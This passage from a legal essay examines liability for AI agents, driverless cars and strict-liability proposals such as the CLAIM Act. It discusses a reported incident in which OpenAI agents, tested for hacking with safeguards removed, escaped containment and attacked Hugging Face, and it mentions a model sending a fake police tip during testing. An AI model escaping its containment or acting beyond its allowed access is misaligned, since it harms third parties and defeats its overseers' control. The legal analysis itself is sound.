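A tenant with a damaged reputation would prefer the American bill because it covers a wider range of losses. The European directive gives claimants more help with evidence, so the parents of a child injured by a machine that nobody understands would probably prefer it.

### Neither regime fits the Hugging Face attack

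Hugging Face could not have claimed against OpenAI under the directive, even if the attack had happened in Europe after 9 December. As a company, it has no right to claim, and its main losses were the costs of investigating the attack and restoring business systems. An individual whose private data the agents copied could not claim for that either, because the directive covers destroyed or corrupted data but not leaks.

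OpenAI would also have a defence, because a manufacturer is not liable if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The research prototype that did most of the hacking had never been on the market. The directive also covers companies that make products for their own use, so if OpenAI had been using the prototype commercially in an office in Dublin, a claimant could argue that it had put the model into service there. But a laboratory test looks more like a step before a product enters service.

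OpenAI was selling GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, but the attack involved a version from which OpenAI had removed the customer version's safeguards. It would be strange to call the public product defective because a version without those safeguards misbehaved.

The AI LEAD Act comes closer because it covers financial harm and defines "developer" to include a company that builds a system for its own use. But the claim for a defective condition requires a defect at the time of "sale or distribution", and the test for careless design refers to the same moment. OpenAI had neither sold nor distributed the prototype. The bill's headings and findings mention harm to businesses, but the section on who may sue lists individuals and attorneys general, not companies. An attorney general might seek an injunction, and the U.S. Attorney General could seek a penalty, but the damages in that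 section are for individuals.

Product liability also fits the OpenAI incident poorly for a more basic reason. OpenAI had asked its models to hack, and the main failure was in the environment that should have contained them. Product liability deals with dangerous things that a company supplies to other people, but a laboratory can do a lot of damage with a powerful model before supplying it to anyone. Negligence is a more natural claim for that damage.

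### An agent that turns off the heating

Product liability works much better once a model is on sale. Suppose a woman uses an AI agent to reduce her elderly father's energy bill. A software company has built the agent on a large developer's model and connected it to his boiler. One freezing night the agent turns the heating off, and he ends up in hospital with hypothermia.

Under the European directive, the father can claim even though he didn't buy or use the agent. He has a physical injury, the software is a product, and the company sold it to save energy. Turning off an old man's heating in freezing weather looks like an obvious malfunction. The company could not rely on terms that his daughter accepted without reading.

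The father could sue the software company as the manufacturer of the whole product, and the model's developer if its component was itself defective. The developer would argue that the problem lay in the software company's decision to give the model full control of a boiler, and would have a defence if the court agreed. If both were liable, he could recover full compensation from either, and they could dispute their shares between themselves.

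An American court could reach much the same result under existing state law if it treated the agent as a product. The father could point to a simple alternative design, a minimum temperature that the agent could not override. Under the AI LEAD Act, the software company would probably count as a developer of the finished system as well as a deployer of the model, so it might still be liable even if the father sued the larger company.

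### What counts as a defect if the model usually works?

If the agent makes a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 runs and neither company can make it perfect, the companies' best argument is that it almost always works. The father would reply that bottles almost never explode either, yet a manufacturer can still be liable when one does.

The comparison to a manufacturing defect is imperfect because a bottle that explodes is physically different from the others, while every copy of the model may be identical, including the one that turned off the heating. The run differed because of a random choice in producing the answer or some detail in the situation. The comparison is still attractive because a company is liable for a manufacturing defect however carefully it inspects its bottles.

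A court could treat the bad run as the departure from the intended design. Developers often publish documents describing how their models should behave, and these could serve as the blueprint. If the document ruled out endangering people to save money, the agent departed from it. This approach would give victims nearly automatic compensation, but developers might respond by publishing vaguer documents. The approach also stretches the idea of a product, since the company supplied a model, not a single night's decision about a boiler.

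It is more natural to treat the failure *rate* as part of the design. Suppose the agent carries out two million runs a day and makes about twenty dangerous mistakes, each causing £500 of harm on average. The total harm is £10,000 a day. A second model that checked each action might catch 90 percent of the mistakes, preventing £9,000 of harm. If the check cost a tenth of a penny per run, or £2,000 a day, leaving it out would make the design defective under a risk-utility test. If it cost a penny per run, or £20,000 a day, the design might pass, and the father would get nothing under that test. The number of runs doesn't affect this comparison, because the cost and the harm both rise with it. But at this volume a one-in-100,000 failure happens every day, so the company can hardly call it unforeseeable.

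Causation can also be hard to prove. If the missing check would have caught 90 percent of mistakes, it would probably have prevented this one. But suppose the best available improvement would have prevented only 40 percent. Leaving it out might still be unreasonable, and would cause eight of the twenty mistakes each day. Each victim would have only a 40 percent chance of being one of those eight, which is below the usual standard of proof, so all twenty could lose.

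Records of the run might solve this problem if an expert could use them to replay the night with the improved model and see what it did. Without such records, European claimants are in a better position, because once they prove a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage if it typically causes damage of that kind. The company could try to rebut this presumption with its 40 percent figure. If courts accepted that rebuttal, the presumption would be least useful where a defect raises the risk of harm but is not its only source.

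European courts start from what the public is entitled to expect, and they have applied that test to rare failures. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English judge applied the 1985 directive to claims by patients who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they could not tell which bags were infected. The judge held that the infected blood was defective because the public was entitled to expect clean blood. He also rejected the defence of undiscoverable defects, because the risk was known even though nobody could detect the virus in a particular bag.

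AI developers similarly know that their models sometimes do dangerous things, though they can't say which run will go wrong. On the reasoning in the blood case, that knowledge would defeat the defence. Later English judges have been less generous to claimants. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), part of an artificial hip broke three years after the operation. The judge held that it was not defective, and thought that courts could weigh a product's risks against its benefits when deciding how much safety people can expect.

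The answer should depend heavily on the system's job. Most people know that a chatbot can get the date of a battle wrong, and few would call it unsafe for that. But people don't expect a heating service to put someone in hospital, even once in 100,000 runs, when a cheap thermostat can enforce a minimum temperature. A harder case is a medical model that misses a tumour once in 100,000 scans when the best doctors miss ten. Calling that model defective for that one miss could discourage hospitals from using something that saves lives.

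A finding that one copy of an AI system is defective could also quickly lead to the same finding about other copies. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the European Court of Justice held that pacemakers and implanted defibrillators could count as defective because they belonged to a group with an abnormal risk of failure, even without proof of a fault in the patient's own device. The recitals to the new directive apply similar reasoning to products from the same production series. Copies of a model version are more alike than any two pacemakers in a series. If a court held that the version controlling the father's boiler was defective, a claimant in another house could argue that the same version was defective there too, and would mainly have to prove that it had caused the harm.

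## Driverless cars: laws that put a company in the driver's place

The father with hypothermia could sue over his heating agent only after it had hurt him, and he would have to argue about whether it was defective. A legislature can act earlier by banning a machine from operating until a company has accepted legal responsibility for it. Driverless cars are the best example so far. An early death in Arizona showed what can happen without such a rule.

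### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe when one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed her. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but never correctly predicted her path. The car's built-in emergency braking was off because Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she kept looking down, and a television show was streaming on her phone.

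A prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Mukherjee and Chang, *Operational Agency*, 2026). Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide and pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment. Federal accident investigators named her inattention as the probable cause but also criticised Uber's supervision and safety culture.

Mukherjee and Chang see the case as an example of people blaming the nearest human, however little control that person had. This is a little unfair to the prosecutors, since Vasquez was able to brake and was employed to do so when necessary. But Uber had recently cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs their help. If Uber had removed Vasquez as well, prosecutors would have had nobody to charge.

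### A company for every car

When no human is driving, the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires a company to take responsibility for the car. Ministers may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive "safely and legally" with no human controlling it or watching in case it needs help. They must judge its safety by published principles, which must aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. That standard is harder to meet than the average driver's, because the average includes people who drive tired or drunk. A car might pass this test on motorways and fail it in cities, so each authorisation specifies where the car may drive itself.

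Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", named in a public register. The entity could be the carmaker or the company that wrote the software. It is responsible for making sure the car continues to pass the test. It must also be in good financial standing, which makes it less likely to be judgment-proof, as Character Technologies may be. If the car travels with nobody able to take control, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with any problems.

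Because a car cannot commit an offence, Parliament provided instead that a vehicle "commits a traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence if a person had been in control. This is close to Huberman's proposal to judge machines by their outward behaviour, but the regulator must assume that it can prove nothing about the imaginary driver's state of mind. That causes few problems, because most traffic offences, such as speeding, don't depend on what the driver was thinking.

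The company bears the consequences of an infraction. Ministers can order it to prevent a repeat, fine it, or make it compensate other road users for loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance. They can also suspend the car's authorisation, if necessary while they are still investigating. They do not have to prove that the company was careless, but the orders and fines do not apply if a separate operator's failure was the only cause.

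Part 2 of the Act recreates a small part of accessory liability. If a vandal deliberately moves a road sign, and a self-driving car goes the wrong way down a street and kills someone, the vandal could face up to 14 years in prison in England and Wales. The prosecution would have to prove that the car committed an infraction, much as it must prove a burglary to convict the lookout, but it would not have to prove that a driver was guilty.

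### What the person in the seat still has to do

Some authorised cars will carry a "user-in-charge", someone who could drive but isn't driving. This person commits no offence if the car runs a red light while he reads the newspaper. This immunity would not have protected Vasquez, because a car does not count as self-driving under the Act if someone has to watch the road.

The immunity normally ends if the car signals him to take over and he fails to do so in time. The car must give him a warning he can notice and enough time to prepare, and it must cope safely if he doesn't respond. He also remains responsible for being fit to drive, which means he can't be drunk, and for matters such as tolls and where he parks. It is a new offence for him to switch on the self-driving system when the car is obviously in a dangerous state.

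This division of responsibility seems fair because each side answers for what it can control. The handover is difficult because a person who has been reading for an hour has to make sense of a busy motorway. The Act leaves the length of the warning to later regulations, and a short one could leave the user-in-charge, like Vasquez, criminally liable after failing to react in time to prevent a crash.

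### Misleading the regulator

The Act's most serious offences for companies concern what they tell the government, not how their cars drive. A company is guilty if it gives false or misleading information relevant to safety, or leaves out information it had to provide. The prosecutor need not prove that anyone meant to deceive, but the company has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions.

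The maximum sentence is five years in prison, which only individuals can serve. A senior manager who consented to the offence is also guilty. The individual the company nominated to answer for the information is guilty too, unless he proves that he himself took all reasonable precautions.

The maximum sentence rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a greater risk of a particular kind of accident, and an accident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. The prosecutor doesn't have to show that an honest report would have prevented the crash, which would often be impossible because nobody can be sure how the regulator would have responded.

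These offences avoid the usual difficulty because the company, not the software, did the forbidden thing. A Californian case shows how useful this can be. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. The robotaxi stopped, then dragged her 20 feet. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), Cruise lost its permit after claims that it had shown officials a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, but prosecutors never charged it over the dragging itself.

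### The insurer pays first

An injured pedestrian will usually care more about compensation than about fines. The UK dealt with compensation earlier, in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim, who doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone who would have been liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer.

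The cyclist in the earlier example, hit by a delivery company's robot, may get nothing if the company took reasonable care. If a self-driving van hits him instead, the van's insurer pays. The insurer, rather than the cyclist, may still have to argue about the software, but it has expert witnesses and a file of similar crashes. If it loses that argument, it bears the cost and spreads it across its customers' premiums.

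The rule covers injury and property damage, but not purely financial loss. The victim's carelessness can still reduce the payment. A car owner who neglects to install a safety-critical software update may lose cover for his own injuries, but the insurer must still pay an injured pedestrian.

### Which parts are in force

The 2018 Act is in force, as Simmons & Simmons note in *Liability to Licensing* (2026), but it applies only to vehicles the government has recognised as able to drive themselves. The most important parts of the 2024 Act were not yet in force in the summer of 2026. Ministers cannot authorise any vehicle until the safety principles take effect, and they were consulting on a draft of them until 9 September, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

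| Rule | Position in summer 2026 |
|---|---|
| Insurer pays first | In force |
| Ban on tampering extended to self-driving software | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Permits for driverless passenger services | In force since 15 May 2026, except for some sanctions |
| Ban on calling other cars "self-driving" in marketing | Due on 7 January 2027 |
| Authorisation, the responsible company and its penalties | Not in force |
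| Immunity for the user-in-charge | Not in force |
| Offences of misleading the regulator about safety | Not in force |

Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September under the old minicab rules. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that a licensed driver must be ready to intervene and remains legally responsible for the car even while the software is driving. The legal arrangement is therefore much the same as it was for the car in Tempe.

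### California's notice of noncompliance

Driverless cars have operated in California for years, but police had no way to ticket them. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a robotaxi belonging to Waymo, Google's sister company, after it made an illegal U-turn. They found no driver, so they contacted the company.

A 2024 California law, AB 1777, lets an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV)'s *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure, which took effect on 1 July 2026. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or gives it to someone the manufacturer has sent. The manufacturer then has 72 hours to forward it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer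 thought the driving was dangerous. A manufacturer that doesn't forward a notice can lose its permit.

A notice is much weaker than a ticket. Piedmont Exedra's *Self-driving cars could receive notices of traffic violations under new law* reports that the bill attached no specific punishment to a notice. The bill's author, Phil Ting, said it would "treat driverless cars as if there was a real person behind the wheel", but a real person would have had to pay a fine. Under the statute, as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, a notice also does not create a presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer can dispute what happened.

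Parking is different because a parking fine falls on the vehicle's owner, whoever parked it. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo had to pay $957,008 for parking offences in San Francisco between January 2025 and July 2026, or about $115 a ticket. California could have made owners pay for driverless U-turns in the same way. The legislature chose to collect information for the DMV instead, which is probably more useful. Waymo can easily afford a few hundred dollars for a U-turn, but the regulator would learn from fifty notices about the same junction that the software had a problem there.

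It is hard to tell how much the police have used the notices since July. Even press accounts of the DMV's most important action against Waymo so far described the incidents behind it without mentioning any notices.

### Waymo loses the freeways

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Within days, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to Waymo's driverless permits for both testing and public service.

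Nobody had proved that Waymo was negligent or that its cars were defective. Waymo said that the Burlingame incident involved no collisions or injuries, so there was no victim to bring a lawsuit. The DMV could still act because a company needs its permission to run driverless cars on public roads. According to the state's utilities regulator, CPUC (2026), the DMV issues a permit only when it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. To return to the freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

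The DMV had gained the power to ban cars from one type of road only a few months earlier. Until April 2026 it could suspend or revoke a permit but not narrow it, and it was reluctant to shut a company down. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV had to persuade Cruise to halve its fleet. The DMV can now restrict the places, hours or weather in which a company operates, or require a human in the car.

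Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and has said its cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If that is true on freeways, the ban may cause injuries by sending passengers back to human drivers. But most of Waymo's driving has been on city streets, so the figure is weaker evidence about freeways. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May, when it recalled its cars over the same problem with construction zones. By June it had reported more than a dozen such incidents, and its fix evidently hadn't worked.

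The restriction also led Waymo to stop its driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's DMV has no authority.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The DMV acted six days after the Burlingame incident, while the verdict in *Benavides v. Tesla* came more than six years after the crash.

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee admitted he had been careless, but the claimants argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot badly and encouraged drivers to trust it too much.

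In August 2025 a federal jury put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. It valued the claimants' losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had already said it would appeal.

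The jury could divide the fault because the law still treated McGee as the driver. British law would also treat him as the driver, because Autopilot requires constant supervision, so neither the immunity nor the insurer-pays rule would have applied to the crash. But the 2024 Act does address the claimants' complaint about trust. If the government hasn't recognised a car as able to drive itself safely, it will be an offence to market it in a way likely to mislead people into thinking it can, whatever the company calls the system.

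The verdict shows that a court can hold a manufacturer liable without a special statute, and for far more than any traffic fine. But it came too late to affect how Autopilot worked in 2019, and it depended on a design-defect claim that took years of expert evidence. A licensing authority can act before anyone is hurt, but it doesn't compensate victims.

### What a general-purpose AI agent lacks

A legislature could fairly easily name a responsible company for each AI agent. This would settle in advance whom the tenant in the rent-collection case should sue. Under the British approach, one company accepts the role before the product goes into use. This would not work as well for a model that anyone can download and run, since there may be no company willing to accept the role.

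The bigger problem is that driving is a single job, while an AI agent may do thousands. A regulator can test a car on motorways and approve it for use there. But the same AI model might collect rent and look for software vulnerabilities, and nobody can test it on everything its users might ask it to do. A regulator could instead approve agents for particular jobs, such as controlling a boiler or making payments, but users value general-purpose agents largely because they aren't limited in this way.

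Road rules also provide a standard of conduct that other activities lack. Suppose Parliament copied its definition of a traffic infraction into the law on hacking. The regulator would ask whether the agent did something that would be an offence if a person did it, assuming the regulator could prove nothing about that person's state of mind. But hacking requires intent, so the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have committed no infraction. Parliament would have to write a new rule about conduct alone, and draft it carefully, because software often harmlessly requests pages it has no right to see.

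OpenAI also had no licence to lose. It needed nobody's permission to restart its hacking tests on 7 July, and no regulator could order it to stop and prove that its containment worked before continuing. Florida's attorney general wants to restrict the company's development of new models, but he must first persuade a judge. A licensing authority for AI could copy the DMV's more limited restrictions, for example by ordering a developer to switch off its agents' access to payments while leaving the rest of the service running.

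A car also has a number plate, which helps identify the company that should receive a notice of noncompliance. The officers in San Bruno knew at once whose robotaxi they had stopped, but Hugging Face could not tell at first whose agents had attacked it, so it would not have known where to send such a notice.

Insurance depends on several of these features. Motor insurers use decades of claims to help set prices, and those claims rarely arrive all at once, whereas a flaw in a popular AI model could lead to many claims at the same time. Driverless cars have a milder version of this problem, since a whole fleet may run the same software. Some lawmakers and academics still want to make AI developers buy insurance.

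The British offence of misleading the regulator would be the easiest part to copy. It requires no defined task, no road rules and no theory about what a model intended, because it concerns only what a company told the government. But a company can be liable for leaving out information only if it had to provide that information, and the state reporting laws arguably didn't cover even the Hugging Face attack.

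## Liability without proof of fault: the CLAIM Act and rival proposals

British insurers must compensate the victims of self-driving vehicles even if nobody was careless. Much older rules also impose liability without fault for harm caused by animals, escaping water and explosives. These rules don't require a wrongdoer. For example, a person who chooses to keep a tiger is liable for the harm it causes, even though the tiger can't commit a tort. Several American lawmakers and academics want to treat AI developers in much the same way.

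### Elephants, horses and reservoirs

In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a circus elephant, upset by a small dog, went after it and knocked down a booth, injuring a woman inside. Patrick Devlin, the judge who imagined the gun seller in *National Coal Board v Gamble*, accepted that this elephant was no more dangerous than a cow. He still held the circus liable, because the law treated all elephants as dangerous, regardless of their training. The animal's state of mind didn't matter either. Devlin said that if someone woke to find an escaped tiger on the bed and had a heart attack, the tiger's friendly mood would be no defence.

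The Animals Act 1971 keeps this rule in England. The keeper of an animal from a dangerous species is liable for the damage it does, however careful he was, with a few exceptions such as damage wholly the victim's own fault. The keeper of a dog or a horse who was not careless is liable only if he knew of the characteristic that made it dangerous. That characteristic must also be unusual for the species, or appear in the species only at particular times or in particular circumstances.

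The last few words decided *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003). Something terrified a group of horses, which broke out of their field onto a main road, where one collided with a car. The owners had fenced the field properly, but the House of Lords still held them liable, by three votes to two, because the owners knew that horses may bolt when badly frightened. American courts apply broadly similar rules to wild animals and to pets with known dangerous tendencies.

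*Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) concerned a mill owner who hired contractors to build a reservoir. The contractors didn't properly seal old mine shafts they found, so the water burst through and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had not been careless himself, but the courts held that a person who brings something onto his land that is likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it there "at his peril". Later English judges narrowed the rule. It applies only if the use of the land is extraordinary and exceptionally risky and the danger escapes from the land, and it does not cover personal injury.

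The American equivalent covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting rock, the standard example. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. A blasting company therefore pays for a neighbour's cracked wall even if it took reasonable care. Driving does not qualify because it is common, so a careful driver does not automatically pay for an accident. Some states use an older test with six factors, including the activity's value to the community.

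### Do the old rules cover frontier AI?

An English court couldn't apply the Animals Act to software, but the Act's rule for known dangers would suit the Hugging Face attack rather well. By 7 July, OpenAI's staff knew that agents taking this test had broken through their restrictions. That knowledge was not enough to show that OpenAI intended the next break-in, but it might be enough for liability under the animal rule, because a keeper needs to know only about the dangerous tendency, not about the particular victim. OpenAI might reply that any similar model would have behaved in the same way, so these ones were not unusual. That reply fails under *Mirvahedy*, since a hacking test with the safeguards off is a fairly particular circumstance.

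*Rylands* would probably fail, although it sounds even more apt because people describe the agents as having escaped. In *Read v Lyons* (1947), a shell exploded inside a munitions factory and injured an inspector, who recovered nothing under *Rylands* because the danger had never left the premises. If OpenAI's models stayed on its own computers and only sent commands over the internet, it is hard to identify anything that left. *Rylands* also protects land, while Hugging Face's losses were mostly financial.

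American law is more promising, but the answer may differ for training, testing and releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time).

Training is uncommon, since few companies can afford it. But a claimant would have to show that it creates a highly significant risk of *physical* harm even with reasonable care, which is difficult if the model has no access to anything outside the data centre. Testing a model's hacking skills with its safeguards off is a better candidate for strict liability because it is unusual and risky, though a judge might say that better containment would have removed most of the risk. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to impose strict liability on a company that had shipped a toxic chemical in a leaking railway car, largely because ordinary care could have prevented the leak.

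Claimants have the opposite problem with released models. They may find it easier to show that some harm is unavoidable, but harder to show that the activity is uncommon, because chatbots are now about as common as cars. They could argue that *developing* chatbots is still rare, but the Restatement makes that argument harder by treating the transmission of electricity as common even though few companies do it.

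A court could still decide that frontier AI is abnormally dangerous, especially after a serious accident. Developers have strengthened the argument by saying publicly that they don't know how to make very powerful models safe. But most judges would probably rather leave such a large step to a legislature.

### The CLAIM Act

On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act (CLAIM Act), according to Targeted News Service. Members of Congress circulate discussion drafts for comment before introducing a bill. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, it would hold developers responsible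 for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

This is the main difference from Hawley and Murphy's bill, under which a developer could avoid liability by using reasonable safeguards. If the CLAIM Act had applied to the Hugging Face attack, the two companies would not have needed to argue whether OpenAI restarted its tests too soon. Hugging Face would have had to prove that OpenAI's agents caused its losses and that the law covered losses of that kind.

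Focusing on third parties makes sense. A user chooses to run an AI agent, benefits from it and may have a contract with the company that supplies it. Hugging Face did not choose to take part in OpenAI's test, and the tenant whose boss received the false email did not choose the rent-collection agent.

But a strict rule needs a limit on the harm it covers, because an agent can harm strangers in ways that nobody should have to pay for. If an agent finds its user a cheaper supplier of printer paper, the old supplier loses a customer. The rules on animals and explosives largely avoid this problem by covering physical damage. The same limit would exclude most of the harm that AI agents do, including nearly all of Hugging Face's losses, while having no limit would let the paper supplier sue. A legislature therefore needs a way to identify "misconduct", the CLAIM Act's word, by an agent that can't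 legally commit a wrong.

### What would a human have owed?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has warned that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them. Stanciuc quotes him as saying, "And yet no one could be liable under current law." In October 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. A person who knowingly sends a fake tip to the police usually commits a crime. If nobody at Anthropic intended it, there may be no offender, and anyone the police wrongly investigated would have to prove that Anthropic had been careless.

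Weil's point holds for cases like this one, but not for every case. A user who wants the crime is guilty of it, and a developer whose carelessness leads to a physical injury can be liable in negligence.

One way to close the gap is to make a company bear the liability a human would have had for the same act. Under a 2025 Rhode Island Senate bill, a developer would be strictly liable to people other than the user if its model did something that would have been negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a human adult had done it, and the user neither intended the act nor could reasonably have expected it.

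*Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from the legal research institute LawAI, calls this the "Fictive Approach" because the law only treats the AI agent as if it had broken a rule. The paper contrasts it with O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal to place real legal duties on AI agents, which could allow the ordinary rule on employers to apply again. A legislature can get the same result more simply by stating who pays when an agent does something that would be a tort if a human did it. British law already does this for cars in its definition of a traffic infraction.

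Under this approach, a company is liable even if it took every care, but only when its AI did something that would have been wrongful if a human had done it. If a medical model misses a tumour that any competent radiologist would have seen, the developer pays, however thoroughly it tested the model. If no radiologist would have seen the tumour, nobody pays. The paper supplier also gets nothing, since a human assistant who found a better price would have done nothing wrong. This approach filters claims much better than a rule that imposes liability whenever an AI agent causes a loss.

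This approach works less well if the imaginary human's liability would have depended on what he knew or intended. A false email to a tenant's boss is defamatory whoever writes it, and American law would usually require only that the writer had been careless about the truth. But fraud requires a lie, so a court would need something like Gervais and Nay's functional test to infer the imaginary human's intention. That test is less troubling here than in a prosecution, because the company would only have to pay compensation.

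### Weil's damages for near misses

In a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argued that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. But strict liability does little to deter a developer from risking a disaster that would bankrupt it or leave no courts to hear the claims, so Weil also proposed punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that a company was running a much larger risk.

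Suppose a company releases a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 billion of damage that the company could never pay. The expected damage is $100 million. Suppose also that there is a one-in-ten chance that the same dangerous tendency first causes a minor accident that reaches a court. The court would have to award an extra $1 billion after the minor accident for the company to face the full expected cost of the disaster.

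The reasoning is sound, but the numbers would be very hard to establish. The two sides' experts could easily differ by a factor of a hundred on the chance of disaster. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely be more than nine times the compensation, which is far too low if the minor accident did only $1 million of damage. Weil's best reply is that the Court has sometimes considered potential as well as actual harm.

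### The Future of Life Institute's threshold

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a model bill in July 2026 that deals with disasters directly. Under Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a frontier developer would be strictly liable if its model caused any of the following, either in one event or over twelve months:

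- at least 100 deaths
- serious injuries to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- at least $1 billion of property damage

The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps), if they are powerful enough to cause such harm. Only the companies that train or control these models would be liable. The bill exempts deployers, users and universities, and voids any contract that makes a smaller business reimburse the developer. If several developers contributed to a model, a victim could recover full damages from any one of them. Victims could sue individually or in a class action within six years of discovering the injury, and attorneys general could seek civil penalties.

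The Institute compares frontier AI to blasting and toxic chemicals, which remain dangerous even with safeguards. Its bill would establish by statute what a claimant would otherwise have to prove under the Restatement. But the bill treats developing a frontier model as ultra-hazardous only if it causes a catastrophe, whereas blasting is abnormally dangerous even when it only cracks a window.

The threshold would have odd effects. A model that kills 99 people falls outside the bill, but a hundredth death would bring all of them within it. Under the twelve-month rule, many small accidents could also count as a catastrophe. The heating agent that makes twenty dangerous mistakes a day would make about 7,300 a year. If one in fourteen seriously injured someone, and the underlying model was the cause, there would be more than 500 serious injuries. The first person injured would not know whether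 he had a claim under the bill until hundreds of others had been injured too.

A high threshold does protect developers from being sued over every mistake, and the bill leaves existing claims in place for smaller harms. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has also drafted a product liability bill that treats the developer as the manufacturer of its model and lists factors, such as testing and human control, for courts to weigh when deciding whether the model is defective.

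The more serious problem is that developers may be unable to pay. The Institute itself says that a single failure could cause more harm than any insurer could absorb, and few developers could absorb it either. Without insurance or something like Weil's punitive damages, victims of the worst disasters would have strong claims against bankrupt companies that couldn't fully compensate them.

### California's AB 316 removes an excuse

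California has taken a much smaller step with AB 316, in force since January 2026, which bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. Baker McKenzie explains that defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or say that someone else was partly to blame. JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* notes that the law does not create strict liability and that a company that tested its system properly can still rely on that testing in its defense.

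Under AB 316, the makers of the household robot that injured an infant couldn't defend themselves by saying that the robot made its own decision. But the family would still have to prove that the makers were at fault, and would lose if the makers had taken every reasonable precaution.

The excuse that an AI acted on its own was already weak. Air Canada tried a version of it over its chatbot and lost under existing law. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford white paper that likewise argues that an AI's autonomy alone should not relieve everyone of responsibility.

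Defendants may also be able to use much of the same evidence to argue that the agent's conduct was unforeseeable. The developer of the rent-collection model could not defend itself in a Californian court by saying that the agent acted on its own, but it could say that nobody would have expected the agent to invent a fraud investigation. An analysis for a California Assembly committee accepts that AI systems may act in ways that humans would not have considered, which is what this defendant would want to prove.

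### The case for keeping fault

The Trump administration agrees that liability should keep AI developers careful, but prefers existing law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "creators are liable for what they build and generate", and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has argued similarly. Stanciuc reports that a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force later told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and repair any harm.

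Bessent's sentence describes strict liability well but not current law, under which Hugging Face might recover nothing from OpenAI. The administration's argument is stronger as a reason to wait, because courts have decided very few cases about AI agents and may extend negligence on their own.

Negligence also has the advantage that the court examines what the developer did, so other developers can learn from the judgment which precautions to take. A strict liability trial may establish only that the model caused the harm. This is a good reason to extend negligence, as Ramakrishnan proposes, instead of replacing it, particularly while nobody in the field agrees on what good practice is.

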